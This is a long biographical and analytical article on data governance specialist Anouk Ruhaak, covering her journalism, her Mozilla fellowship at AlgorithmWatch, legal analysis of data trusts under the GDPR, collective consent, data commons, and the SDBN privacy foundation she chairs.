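# Anouk Ruhaak: from software development to data governance and privacy litigation

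## Economics, software and journalism before 2019

Anouk Ruhaak specialises in data governance, the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use and share data, and for what purpose. She advises organisations and communities on designing such rules, and she chairs Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland (SDBN), a Dutch foundation that sues technology companies over privacy. She worked as an economic analyst, a software developer and a data journalist before becoming a Mozilla Fellow in 2019 at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making.

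### Data governance and individual consent

Any organisation that holds data governs it, even if it has no written rules. A hospital decides which staff may open a patient's file, and a social media company decides whether outside researchers may study its feed. Some of these decisions are set out in laws and contracts, and others in the access settings of a database, where only the engineers see them.

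Data governance involves more than protecting privacy, because withholding data can also do harm. In 2011 the Netherlands abandoned a national electronic patient file, mostly because of privacy concerns. Seven years later Platform Investico (2018), the Dutch investigative journalism platform where Ruhaak was then working, reported that emergency doctors and out-of-hours GPs regularly did not know their patients' medical history. The chair of the Dutch emergency medicine association said that people had died because there was no national file. Doctors were passing on records by fax, post, WhatsApp and telephone, yet most GPs were boycotting the system that had replaced the national file. Both sides had a point, but they lacked record-sharing terms that doctors and patients would trust. Data governance specialists work out such terms.

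Ruhaak discusses the benefits of data as well as its dangers on her personal website, *Anouk Ruhaak*. She writes that data could help people make better decisions, allocate resources and coordinate their actions, and that control over it should become more democratic, transparent and fair. A short biography from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, also titled *Anouk Ruhaak*, describes her aim as "shifting agency from data collector to those the data is about".

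The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, is the European Union's main data protection law. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. An organisation may process such data only on one of six legal grounds: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or the organisation's own "legitimate interests", which count only if the person's interests and rights do not outweigh them.

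The GDPR does not require consent for every use of personal data, but consent is the legal ground that people notice, because they have to do something. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box does not count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, with a limited number of exceptions, one of which is explicit consent.

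Most of the rights in the GDPR also belong to individuals. Each person can ask for a copy of their own data, have it corrected, object to its use or, in some cases, have it erased. The law also gives organisations duties that apply regardless of what any individual chooses. TNO (2018), the Dutch applied research institute, identified transparency about the analysis and the explainability of automated decisions as the most important of these duties for self-learning algorithms.

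That works best when the person choosing can understand what she is agreeing to and is the only one affected. Often, other people are affected too. Someone who lets an app read her phone's address book hands over the names and numbers of everybody in it without their consent. Economists call harm that a transaction causes to outsiders a negative externality. In its blog profile *Anouk Ruhaak*, the Mozilla Foundation says she promotes governance models that protect society from "the negative externalities of data sharing".

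### Rabobank and the startups

Ruhaak has a background in software and political economics, the study of how political institutions and economic interests shape one another. The fullest outline of her early career is MyData's *Anouk Ruhaak* (2020), a speaker biography for an online conference on personal data. According to the biography, she first worked as an economic analyst at Rabobank, a Dutch cooperative bank, and as a software developer for startups in Berlin and San Francisco, and later moved into investigative journalism and data governance consulting. It gives no dates for this work, does not name the startups, and leaves unclear whether she worked for the bank or the startups first.

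Ruhaak lists political economist, data journalist and software developer side by side among her "past lives", and says only that each role shaped how she thinks about power, accountability and the place of data in people's lives. She does not explain there why she left banking or programming. Neither the order of events nor her own descriptions suggest that she was an engineer who later discovered politics.

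In another version of the website, Ruhaak adds "system thinking" to the list and tells prospective clients that the combination lets her bring together the technical, organisational and legal sides of federated data systems. In these systems, several parties keep their own data but make it usable to one another. This is a consultant's sales pitch, but the underlying point is sound. A rule that researchers may see only totals, not individual records, does little to protect privacy if the software lets them download the whole table, and someone who has built software is more likely to check whether it does.

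### Data journalism at Platform Investico

Investico produces long investigations with other Dutch media, including the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, the newspaper *Trouw* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur*. It published 24 between April 2017 and March 2018. Ruhaak worked there as a data journalist, someone who finds, builds and analyses datasets for a story and turns the results into charts and maps. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Meet our Mozilla Fellow*, an announcement of her fellowship, her subjects were surveillance and privacy. Two pieces of her work can be dated, both to March 2018, and only one is about surveillance.

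That month the Netherlands was about to hold a referendum on a new law for its intelligence and security services. Opponents called it the *sleepwet* (dragnet law) because it would let the services tap internet cables and so collect the communications of people who were not suspected of anything. The public debate was mainly about whether the power was necessary and what its risks were. Investico examined whether collecting data on this scale works and what intelligence services in comparable European countries were doing, two questions that had received less attention.

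The Dutch and foreign experts whom Investico consulted said that collecting data automatically and in bulk to find unknown terrorist threats was ineffective and even counterproductive, because the growing mass of irrelevant data made the threats harder to find.

The European comparison was harder because Platform Investico found that no such overview existed in the Netherlands or elsewhere in the EU. Its data desk therefore collected information from about ten European experts and compiled a dataset that let readers compare the powers and practices of intelligence services across the EU and in Norway. On 14 March, a week before the vote, Homolova and Ruhaak (2018) presented the European services in five maps in *Zo ‘sleept’ de rest van Europa* ("How the rest of Europe trawls"). Ruhaak's co-author, Adriana Homolova, also wrote for *De Groene Amsterdammer*. Investico also put an interactive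 map online.

Ten or so experts is a small base for such a wide comparison. Intelligence services also keep their methods secret, so the dataset is probably more reliable about what the law permits than about what the services do. Still, it gave Dutch readers something to compare the proposal with, which they had not had before. According to Investico's annual overview, the law's effectiveness gradually became an issue in the campaign, and voters went on to reject the law by a narrow margin. It is not known how much the reporting contributed to either, and Investico had reason to present its work favourably when reviewing its own year.

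Much data collection does not depend on individual consent. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and intelligence services do not ask permission from the people whose cables they tap. Any say the Dutch had over the dragnet was collective, through parliament and the referendum.

Ruhaak's other documented work that month was about labour exploitation. Young journalists in Investico's masterclass had followed the cases of a Chinese cook, a Moroccan greenhouse worker and an Indonesian cleaner. They concluded that human trafficking and labour exploitation in the Netherlands almost always go unpunished, even when the authorities know about them. There were fifty times as many reports as convictions, and most cases never reached the authorities. Government rules added to the problem by making it easy to bring in Asian cooks and au pairs, who then depended on their employers. The labour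 inspectorate, the police and the public prosecutor all admitted they were falling short.

Ruhaak, whom Investico names as its data editor, made the chart that compared the large number of potential victims with the number of court cases. Her role in the investigation was a supporting one, but the chart showed its central finding, that a legal right was almost entirely unenforced.

Investico published several other privacy investigations in this period, though it does not credit Ruhaak with them. In October 2017 it reported that debt collection agencies had built profiles of nearly all of the country's eight million households and were selling the information without having told the people concerned, who therefore had no chance to refuse consent.

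The next year's overview, Platform Investico's *Diepgravende journalistiek ten behoeve van het publieke debat* (2019), describes a similar gap in a new European law on payments. Investico and the news site Follow the Money found that from 2019 companies that trade in financial information could obtain citizens' confidential payment data without their permission. As in the address book problem, a customer who opens her account to such a company also exposes the people she has paid, because a bank statement shows the other party to each transfer.

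Another Investico investigation found that companies were monitoring staff on a large scale, including their visits to the company doctor and how "engaged" they were. It also found that some companies made applicants take online tests with little scientific basis. The GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given is so hard to meet at work because an applicant who needs the job is in no position to refuse.

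People whose data a company has misused can complain to the national regulator, which in the Netherlands is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In January 2019, eight months after the GDPR began to apply, Platform Investico published a profile of the regulator. Its reporters had interviewed all of the regulator's chairs and dozens of staff members, politicians and others involved. They concluded that governments had deliberately kept the regulator small and weak from the start to avoid hurting business, and that it could not keep up with complaints.

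### Consulting for the Open Data Institute

Ruhaak also consulted for the Open Data Institute, a London non-profit that helps companies and governments publish, share and use data. AlgorithmWatch lists the institute and Investico as her work before Mozilla, while MyData describes her more generally as a data governance consultant in those years. Neither says what she did for the institute or whether the consulting overlapped with her journalism.

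A reporter can stop once she has shown that a company or a government department is mishandling data, but a consultant's clients want to know how to manage their data, including who should get access, who should decide on new requests and what should happen when someone breaks the rules. Ruhaak still does consulting work and offers it on her website.

### Radical Engineers and other communities

Outside her paid work, Ruhaak has founded several communities of people in technology. She names one, Radical Engineers, which she was running at the time of the MyData conference in December 2020. It connects volunteer developers with projects that try to improve the structure of economic and social systems. Campaign groups and small co-operatives need such volunteers because they can rarely pay programmers what a software company does.

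Her own account of the organisation is more openly political. Ruhaak argues that fighting the symptoms is not enough in the face of mass extinction, a warming planet and rising inequality, and that people have to rethink the economic and social systems that produce them. She founded Radical Engineers to give "radical organisations" the technical resources they need to be effective. On this view, a volunteer's time is better spent on a group that wants to change who owns or runs something than on one that eases the effects of the current system. Neither description names an organisation that received help or any software that was produced, so it is hard to tell how far the idea was put into practice.

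She also lists roles as a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for political technologists, who apply technical skills to politics and public life, and as an ambassador for the Embassy Network, a group of co-living houses whose residents choose to share a home and run it together. Ruhaak presents both roles as part of one effort to build "communities of trust" across social groups and countries, in which people can try out new forms of governance, economic systems and solidarity.

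## The Mozilla Fellowship at AlgorithmWatch and the case for data trusts

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, places fellows with other organisations for a limited period. In 2019–2020, ten non-profits and civil society groups hosted fellows, including AlgorithmWatch and the digital rights groups Access Now and EDRi. Mozilla particularly wanted people who could contribute to "better machine decision making".

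Ruhaak held her fellowship from Mozilla but worked in AlgorithmWatch's team, and MyData describes her as "embedded" there. In its call for applicants, AlgorithmWatch invited the fellow to take part in all of its research and advocacy, and preferred someone who could spend at least part of the time in its Berlin office.

Outsiders had few ways to check automated systems such as the software that ranks social media posts. AlgorithmWatch therefore wanted the fellow to help build a Data Donation Platform, through which volunteers would give researchers records of what online services had shown them. The fellow would gain experience managing a medium-sized software project and would present it in public. Ruhaak could program, but in her writing on data trusts she addressed who should control data once people have handed it over.

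Ruhaak later became a research fellow at AlgorithmWatch, according to its staff page, which gives no start or end date for that role. AlgorithmWatch had expected her to stay for "almost a year", but it still called her its Mozilla Fellow in December 2020, so she seems to have changed titles later than planned.

### Data donation

A social media company can look up what its system showed to every user. Outside researchers usually cannot see those records or the code, and each user sees only her own feed. With data donation, users give researchers a record of what they see. If several thousand people donate their search results for the same politician, researchers can compare them to check whether the platform treats some groups differently.

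The planned platform relied on a browser plug-in. Volunteers would open an account, choose which research projects to support and keep control of their data. AlgorithmWatch also wanted to open the platform to other non-profits and researchers, and it promised a governance structure to keep the data safe and maintain the quality of the research.

In one AlgorithmWatch project, data donated by volunteers showed that Instagram's algorithm favoured photos of scantily clad users, according to the media research blog snurb.info. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied it. Nobody outside the company could easily settle the dispute, because AlgorithmWatch had only a sample of the data and Facebook held the full records.

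AlgorithmWatch's larger data donation project was DataSkop. From 15 July to 25 August 2021, volunteers donated the recommendations and search results YouTube showed them on topics related to the German federal election. A second campaign, on TikTok's recommendations, followed in January 2023.

People who volunteer for such a project are probably more interested in politics and technology than the average user. The data they donate shows what a system recommended, but not why. A donated feed may also contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part, much like the address book an app copies from someone's phone.

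Ruhaak's documented contribution was to the governance of donated data. She asked whether a trust could hold the data, who the trustees would be and which researchers should have access. It is unclear how much she worked on the software or the individual studies.

### The 2019 article

*Data Trusts* (Ruhaak, 2019) starts with a passenger who dislikes something Uber does. Uber will not discuss it with her. She can delete the app, but the company will hardly notice, and deleting it is not a realistic option if Uber is her only way to get to work.

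Ruhaak asks who may collect data, who may access it and who may use it. She considers it more important to ask who will decide each of these questions in the future. People may have the right to see their own data, for instance, but no say over who else sees it. In practice companies make most of these decisions because they own the sensors and store the data. Even in a public project such as a smart city, a consulting firm often chooses what to record. Company directors have a duty to their shareholders, and a company with good intentions may get a new owner.

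Data protection law gives people rights against these companies, but Ruhaak argues that people often cannot use those rights freely. A worker who refuses surveillance may lose her job, and someone who leaves a social network may lose touch with friends. Ruhaak adds that many regulators are understaffed and wait for complaints. Investico had reported similar problems at the Dutch regulator that January.

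She considers three other remedies before proposing her own. Breaking up the large technology companies would give people more choice, but search and social media work better with many users, and smaller companies competing for attention might make their products even more addictive. She writes that people want to leave Facebook and still talk to their friends. That is a case for making services interoperable, which regulators can require without breaking up a company. She also opposes nationalisation because it is unclear which government would take over a global company and whether people want any government to control their data.

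Ruhaak is more sympathetic to personal data stores, which let users keep their own data and decide who gets it. But she objects that most people lack the knowledge and time to make so many decisions. A data trust would also separate the people who control data from those who use it, but trustees would make the decisions.

Ruhaak defines a data trust as an arrangement in which people hand over data, or rights over data, to a trustee, who may be a person or an organisation. The trustee manages the data for a specific purpose on behalf of beneficiaries, who can be the people who provided the data, another group or society at large. A company or researcher who wants to use the data has to ask the trustee.

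The trustee has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally in the beneficiaries' interest. Ruhaak compares it to a doctor's duty to do what is best for a patient. Unlike an ordinary supplier, a fiduciary may not put its own profit first, even if it keeps to the contract. Under Ruhaak's definition, trustees therefore cannot have a profit motive or any other conflicting interest in the data.

The trustee has bargaining power because it controls access to many people's data. A company that wants the data has to accept the trustee's conditions, and if it breaks them, the trustee can withdraw access to all of it. Ruhaak likens data trusts to trade unions because an employer can replace one worker who walks out, but not the whole workforce.

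She planned case studies of AlgorithmWatch's donation platform and CoverUS, an American health startup that wanted to help its members collect their health data and use it to get better access to care. Ruhaak had not yet decided who would run a trust for the donation platform, but her definition of a data trust is detailed enough to show how one might work.

Suppose a volunteer installs the plug-in, which records the videos that YouTube recommends to her. Her records go to the trust with those of several thousand others, and the trust's founding document allows their use only for research into how platforms treat their users. A university group applies for the records from the weeks before an election. The trustees review the application so that the volunteers don't have to. They check that the study fits the trust's purpose, that no trustee has a stake in it, and that the researchers are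 asking for no more detail than they need. They approve the application on condition that the group shares the records with nobody else, and they end its access if it later gives them to a party's campaign staff. The trustees refuse a marketing firm that wants the same records, even if it offers to pay.

Ending access does not retrieve copies the researchers have already made, and Ruhaak points out that data is hard to erase once someone has collected it. The trustees would be safer if they let researchers analyse the records only on the trust's own computers.

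Bargaining with Uber would be harder because Uber collects data directly through its app, whereas the donation platform would hold its own copy. The trustees would have to exercise passengers' legal rights on their behalf, for example by withdrawing everyone's consent at once. Uber would still be entitled to know where to pick up a passenger, because it needs that information to fulfil its contract with her. Threatening to withdraw consent would therefore work only for data that Uber wants for other purposes, and only if the law let trustees exercise those rights.

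### Data trusts under German and European law

In 2020 that was an open question in Germany. Two government commissions had recommended looking into data trusts, but nobody in the country had set one up, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Data Trusts* (2020). With support from the ZEIT Foundation, Ruhaak and AlgorithmWatch drew up questions for a legal opinion from Michael Funke, a Berlin lawyer. Funke concluded that existing law allowed data trusts only in part (*Die Vereinbarkeit von Data Trusts mit der Datenschutzgrundverordnung (DSGVO)*, "The compatibility of data trusts with the GDPR", 2020).

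The trust comes from English law. A person called the settlor transfers an asset to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must keep it separate from her own property and use it only for the beneficiary. If the trustee misuses the asset, the beneficiary can take her to court. The beneficiary's claim also survives the trustee's bankruptcy. In the usual proposal for a data trust, the person who provides the data is both settlor and beneficiary.

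A trust of this kind needs a right that its owner can give away completely. Funke found that the GDPR does not allow this, because its rights belong to the person the data is about, and a trust cannot become that person. Giving the rights away would also mean giving up all protection of one's data, bypassing limits that legislators set deliberately. People also cannot license part of these rights, the way authors can with copyright.

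Trustees might still act as a person's representative, using her rights in her name while she keeps them. Funke says this depends on what the trustees want to do.

| What the trustees want to do | Can they take over the right? | Can they act as representatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow others to use the data | No | Disputed |
| Ask for a copy, a correction or erasure | No | Disputed |
| Take action against unlawful use | No | Yes, if they are a qualifying non-profit; otherwise disputed |

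Article 80(1) of the GDPR contains the exception for non-profits that have public-interest aims in their statutes and are active in data protection. Funke thought representation was defensible on the disputed points, but warned that a court or regulator could reasonably decide otherwise. Trustees who enforced people's rights might also need a licence under the German law on legal services.

Funke suggested using an ordinary legal entity, such as a non-profit association or a limited company, instead of an English trust. German law does not automatically impose a trustee's duties on such an entity, but a contract can easily add them. Another possibility is a network of contracts between the people who provide data, the organisation and the users.

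The organisation would still need a legal ground for passing on the data. Funke considered a contract with each person the safest general option, provided it clearly set out how the organisation would choose the users. Sensitive data would usually require consent. For scientific research the GDPR permits fairly broad consent, though nobody knew exactly how broad. Asking each person before every transfer was the only approach that nobody could challenge, but it would defeat the purpose of having trustees.

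Funke preferred that the EU create a new role in the GDPR for organisations that hold and exercise people's rights, with special obligations to prevent abuse. Failing that, legislators could explicitly permit representation, or the European data protection authorities could jointly clarify what the present text allows. He advised against leaving the change to national parliaments because a German law might conflict with EU law.

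These conclusions are Funke's, although Ruhaak helped to frame the questions. In December 2020, AlgorithmWatch published her own report, *Data trusts in Germany and under the GDPR*, which considers data trusts as an alternative approach to data governance. AlgorithmWatch said at the time that it would next examine whether it could set up a trust within DataSkop. It is unclear whether DataSkop ever had trustees.

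In June 2021 the Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme, was still funding work on whether the GDPR lets people delegate their rights to a trust. The EU has since passed the Data Governance Act, which regulates organisations that act as go-betweens for data. Pascal Sierek (2025) finds that the act and the German Civil Code leave considerable room to build a data trust by contract. *Datentreuhänder als Schlüssel zum Datenteilen* ("Data trustees as the key to data sharing"), a 2025 German study of trustee projects by Technopolis Group, still recommends greater legal certainty.

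### Objections to data trusts

Funke's opinion supports a basic objection to data trusts, that people cannot transfer the rights the trustees would need. Most supporters answer that representation would be enough if the law clearly allowed it. Aline Blankertz discussed extending Article 80 in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Designing Data Trusts* (2020). A year later, in *On regulation for data trusts*, she and Louisa Specht proposed letting certified organisations give or refuse consent for their users, as "authorized agents" do in California. In 2019, Ruhaak had asked whether existing regulation left room for data trusts and answered that people should test different models in practice.

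Funding is a problem because Ruhaak rules out trustees with a profit motive. Someone has to pay for secure storage, legal advice and the hours trustees spend on requests. Blankertz and Specht doubt that anyone has much incentive to run a strictly neutral trust. The options in Blankertz's earlier paper are public money, a levy or a membership fee. Public money would make the trustees depend on the state, which conflicts with Ruhaak's doubts about government control. A fee would make them depend on their members, which would encourage loyalty to those members but discourage people from joining. At CoverUS, a trust would have had to be independent of the startup. Ruhaak hoped the pilots would show what incentives and constraints such partners have.

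A trust also needs many members before it can bargain. If two hundred passengers threaten to withdraw their data, Uber can ignore them as easily as it ignores two hundred people who delete the app. But people have little reason to join until the trust has enough members to achieve something. Specht-Riemenschneider and Kerber (2022), in *Designing Data Trustees*, found this difficulty among existing services that manage people's consent, which few people use because they offer too little benefit. They propose obliging companies to respect these services' decisions and setting technical standards so that the systems work together, which would make a trust useful even to its first member.

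Existing organisations might also take on the role. When the RSA, a British charity, republished Ruhaak's article in 2020, one reader suggested that trade unions could act as trustees for employees' data, and another thought that consumer organisations might be interested. Both kinds of organisation already have members, staff and an income, so using them seems more realistic than recruiting Uber passengers one by one, and it fits Ruhaak's own comparison.

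Another RSA reader took that comparison as a warning, because union leaders can be politically partisan or out of step with their members, and they have to weigh short-term against long-term interests. Members of a data trust might object to a company using their data to develop a medicine that later benefits everyone.

Ruhaak relies on fiduciary duty to keep trustees honest, but the duty's effect depends on who the beneficiaries are. She allows a trust to serve society at large, so trustees could fulfil their duty while approving a use that the people who provided the data dislike. Funke explains that in an English trust, a settlor (the person who puts property into the trust) generally has no claim against a trustee who departs from the trust's purpose, unless the settlor is also a beneficiary. At most, the settlor can reserve the power to replace the trustee. People who donate data would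 be better protected if the founding document named them as beneficiaries or let them vote trustees out.

Van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022), in *Can we trust trust-based data governance models*, see dangers in all models in which someone else decides for citizens, especially data trusts. Companies may also use the name for their own purposes. Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts* links the sudden interest in the idea partly to the plan for a "civic data trust" in Sidewalk Toronto, a smart city project, and attributes much of the public debate to well-funded groups that want to maximise data sharing. Ruhaak's ban on conflicts of interest would stop a company from being trustee of data it wants to use, but someone would have to enforce it.

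Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence offered a different safeguard in their 2019 proposal for "bottom-up" data trusts. They wanted many trusts with different aims and terms, so that people could choose one that matched their wishes. But having more trusts would also divide the members among them, leaving each trust with less bargaining power with a company such as Uber.

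## Collective consent and data commons, from 2020

A data trust leaves decisions about data to trustees. In *When One Affects Many*, a 2020 essay for Mozilla, Ruhaak asked more broadly which decisions should belong to individuals, which to governments and which to the people whom the data affects. She uses the term "collective consent" for a decision that the affected people make together instead of individually.

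### The argument for deciding together

Ruhaak starts by observing that one person's data can reveal facts about others. DNA does so because relatives share it. Data about one "thirty-something year old hipster", as she calls herself, may also show statistical patterns that insurers or landlords then use to profile others like her, even if those people have shared nothing and don't know her.

People who share data also tend to consider mostly the risk to themselves. Ruhaak cites the legal scholars Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel, who argue that privacy is a public good. It depends on everyone's care, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. Because consent is individual, someone who benefits personally from sharing data can decide for many other people, and will probably share it even when the risk to society is much larger.

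Ruhaak also returns to two problems from her case for data trusts. People lack the time and knowledge to judge every request for their data, and they often have no real option to refuse. Both problems would exist even if a person's data affected no one else, and a good adviser or a ban on take-it-or-leave-it terms could ease them. Only the effect on other people is a reason to give those people a say.

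Ruhaak would keep individual consent for data that describes only one person, such as a phone number or a bank account. She thinks governments should prohibit some data collection and some uses altogether, especially when the data describes several people and nobody can change it, as with DNA. She proposes collective consent for the cases in between, because a government cannot weigh the risks and benefits for every group and situation.

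The boundaries are less clear than her examples suggest. In *How data trusts can protect privacy* (2021), an article for MIT Technology Review, Ruhaak wrote that someone's income statements could affect a neighbour's chances of getting a loan. If so, very little financial data belongs to the individual alone.

The fact that a decision affects other people also doesn't mean they should make it. People tell their doctors about their parents' illnesses without asking for the family's consent. If the danger is that insurers will use genetic data, a law against that use would protect relatives without requiring anyone to consult them. In the 2021 article, Ruhaak doubted that broad regulation could cover the many ways of collecting and using data. That is a good answer for medical research, where the same records could be used in a useful study or a careless one, but it is weaker for insurance,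 where legislators can name the harmful use in advance.

### A relative's DNA

Ruhaak's article mentions 23andMe, a company that analyses its customers' DNA. Suppose a woman sends in a sample, and the company finds a rare variant, inherited from one parent, that raises her risk of cancer. If one person in 400 carries the variant, the best estimate of her brother's chance of carrying it was 0.25% before the test. It is now 50%, and a cousin on the same side of the family has a 25% chance. Neither relative has sent the company anything, and they may not want to know.

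If the woman decides alone, her brother has no say. If the family decides by majority, he may be outvoted. Requiring unanimity would protect him but would also let him stop her from taking a test that could save her life.

The family could separate the test from later uses of the data. The woman would decide whether to take the test, since the result matters most to her, and the relatives would decide together whether the company may pass the data to researchers. But the company would have to offer that choice and know who the relatives are, so it would have to collect more information about the family to protect their privacy.

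Ruhaak's main example is a group of patients with the same cancer. They want to support research but fear that their data could reach a future employer. If half of them share it, outsiders can infer a good deal about the rest. She suggests that the patients decide together who gets access and on what conditions. Because they have the same illness and probably want similar things from research, they can agree more easily than, say, the users of a social network.

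### Membership, voting and refusal

Ruhaak proposes that the group consist only of the people a decision affects. For the cancer data, this would mean the patients and their families, perhaps with guidance from doctors or patient organisations. An elected representative could speak for people who cannot take part, including those not yet born.

The rule works best when the group is small. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites research on donated chat messages that recommended considering collective consent, since every chat has several participants. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers faced the same problem when their feeds contained friends' posts. But a city's sensors may record millions of people who have no contact with one another. *Through thick and thin*, an article on data commons, points out that many proposals rely on "community" but give far less attention to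 what the word means.

For large groups, Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies". Organisers would select members at random so that the assembly resembled the affected population. Members would hear from different parties, discuss whether to consent and set conditions. Ireland has used similar assemblies to consider same-sex marriage and abortion. One of the paper's two scenarios is consent to train generative AI, for which developers often reuse data that someone else collected for another purpose. The researchers leave trials of the design to later work.

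Ruhaak leaves the choice of voting system open. Whether a group votes directly or through representatives, and whether it needs a majority or unanimity, would depend on its size, the sensitivity of the data and the number of decisions it makes each day. She prefers arrangements that make decision-makers easy to replace, as elections do.

Ruhaak would allow the group's needs to override a member's wishes unless that violated the member's human rights or data protection rights. She compares this to a state, which may tax the rich at a higher rate but may not torture anyone, even to save many lives. She acknowledges that the difficult cases lie between these extremes.

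Suppose the cancer patients vote to share their data and one of them refuses. Where researchers rely on consent, the GDPR lets her withhold it. Her records stay out of the study, but the other patients' records may still reveal something about her. A patient who wants to share her data after the group votes against sharing poses a harder problem. Ruhaak says a group can enforce its rules most easily when it controls access to the data, but this patient can request her own file from the hospital and give it to anyone she likes.

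Ruhaak proposes changing the law to give people a right to let a third party, ideally a fiduciary, manage their data rights. She compares this to a landowner who hires a company to decide who may enter her land but can take back control at any time. Being able to take back control protects members from a bad manager, but it also lets a patient share data that the other members voted to withhold. To make the vote binding, legislators would have to restrict what people may do with their own data, which is a much larger step than letting them appoint a manager.

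### Data commons and Ostrom's principles

Ruhaak continued to recommend data trusts after she took up collective consent, and her 2021 article makes the same comparisons to trade unions and doctors in support of them. But in her essay for Mozilla, she describes the trust as one of several ways to decide collectively, alongside data cooperatives and data commons.

A data commons is a shared data resource and the system a community uses to govern it. The people who produce or use the data make the rules themselves, though they may elect representatives to handle daily work. A commons may keep most of its data private or sell insights from it.

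The idea draws on Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. The "tragedy of the commons" is the theory that people with free access to such a resource will use it until it is gone. Ostrom found communities that had avoided this for generations, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight principles they had in common.

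*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns the principles into questions for people setting up or running a data commons. It draws on earlier work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and on a similar project for open-source software.

| Ostrom's principle | Application to a data commons |
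|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A defined purpose helps settle who may contribute, use the data and make decisions |
| Appropriate rules | Contributors benefit, and the rules limit harm |
| Collective choice | People can influence the rules that affect them |
| Monitoring | Users help check the quality of the data and how others use it |
| Graduated sanctions | The penalty depends on intent and harm |
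| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes cheaply and know which ones belong in court |
| Right to self-governance | The community checks that its decisions comply with data protection law |
| Nested organisation | Commons can work together or split into smaller ones |

Ruhaak's cancer patients could use the principles to plan for a breach. They might suspend a researcher's access for a month if she sends records to a colleague by mistake, but exclude her permanently and go to court if she sells them to an insurer. They could also divide a national commons into groups for different cancers, so that patients with a rare hereditary type set their own terms.

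Ostrom's principles may not apply easily to data. Purtova (2021), in *Socializing Data Value*, distinguishes the claim that people should hold data in common from the claim that data is a common-pool resource, like a fishery. Ostrom derived her principles from common-pool resources, so Purtova objects to researchers who make only the first claim but still use the principles.

A data commons can run short of money and contributors' time, which the framework covers in separate questions, even though copying a dataset, unlike catching fish, leaves the original intact. Privacy can also be depleted, because each cancer patient who shares her records leaves the others with less of it. The principles are therefore a sensible checklist, but only long-term studies can show whether they help data commons survive, as they did fisheries.

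### Mozilla, the Ostrom Workshop and consulting

When the framework appeared in December 2021, the Mozilla Foundation listed Ruhaak as a Senior Fellow and as a Visiting Scholar at the Ostrom Workshop, a research centre at Indiana University Bloomington. The workshop sponsored the project.

Ruhaak was also a 2021–2022 fellow at the Data Futures Lab, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The lab funds and supports projects that try to give people more control over data, and its fellows advise them. Mozilla, the Siegel Family Endowment and Luminate fund the lab. Sylvie Delacroix, who had proposed "bottom-up" data trusts with Neil Lawrence, was a fellow there in 2021.

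Ruhaak was one of the experts who contributed to the lab's preparatory research. *An Ecosystem Study of Alternative Data Governance* (2021), by Katya Abazajian, draws on interviews with 20 organisations between November 2020 and January 2021. Abazajian concluded that explanations of particular governance models might not appeal to the public, and that credit unions and trade unions could be good places to start.

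In 2022, Ruhaak and Greg Bloom, a co-author of the framework, led a session at Mozilla's festival to improve the framework's questions with participants. The session description, MozFest's *Governing the data commons* (2022), includes one of her few documented statements about AI. It says that people with the capital to build data systems and AI often decide alone what to build and how, whereas applying Ostrom's principles would involve the people affected. In her 2021 article, Ruhaak noted that the British government had proposed data trusts in 2017 to make larger datasets available for training AI. Neither passage addresses whether developers should need a group's consent before training AI on its data.

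On her website, Ruhaak lists her positions at Mozilla and the Ostrom Workshop as past roles. The biography does not list an affiliation with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. She consults on models "from data trusts to data commons" but names no clients.

### Adoption by 2026

Data commons were already widespread when Ruhaak began writing about them. Van Geuns and Brandusescu (2020) reviewed more than 250 publications and compiled a database of more than 110 initiatives for the Data Futures Lab's *Shifting Power Through Data Governance*. Of the approaches they studied, data commons had the most real-world applications, including Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. But contributors to those projects mostly supply facts about the world, not sensitive records about themselves, so the projects' success is weak evidence that a commons would work for Ruhaak's cancer patients.

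Driver's Seat, another of their examples, is closer to her original complaint about Uber. It was a cooperative of drivers who used an app to collect and pool their driving data, so they could see information that companies such as Uber usually keep secret. When it sold data to city agencies, it shared the profits with the drivers. Because the drivers collected the data themselves, they did not have to persuade Uber to hand it over.

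Data trusts have made less progress. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) described their implementation as preliminary and reported no known initiative to set one up for AI training data. *Terms of Care* (2026), a paper on data governance by disability communities, still found substantial legal and practical obstacles. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more positive. It ranks data as the most institutionally developed of the five parts of AI it considers for commons governance, though partly because data governance is older than today's large AI models and has a mature vocabulary.

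The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires data intermediaries to notify a national authority and prohibits them from using the data they handle for their own purposes. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Legislating on Data Commons* explains that the act also introduced data cooperatives into EU law. Legal recognition may make such organisations easier to trust, but it does not solve the membership, funding and GDPR problems that data trusts face.

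Some projects that use the language of the commons leave important decisions to a board. At a seminar on data commons in June 2025, Vivienne Ming described The Human Trust, which pools medical, educational and legal records to build AI models of human development. People who provide records receive wellness recommendations. According to The GovLab's *Fourth Wave of Open Data Seminar* (2025), the board approves a project if it would "advance Human Development". Under Ostrom's principle of collective choice, the people in the records would also have a say in what counts as an advance.

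## Chairing a foundation that sues technology companies, 2022 to 2026

Ruhaak wanted data trusts to bargain with companies before they used people's data, whereas SDBN goes to court for people whose data a company has already used. The foundation dates from 20 December 2021, and its statutes commit it to defending anyone harmed by a privacy violation. It concentrates on companies that collect personal data to target advertising. Between September and December 2023 it sued X, Amazon and Adobe.

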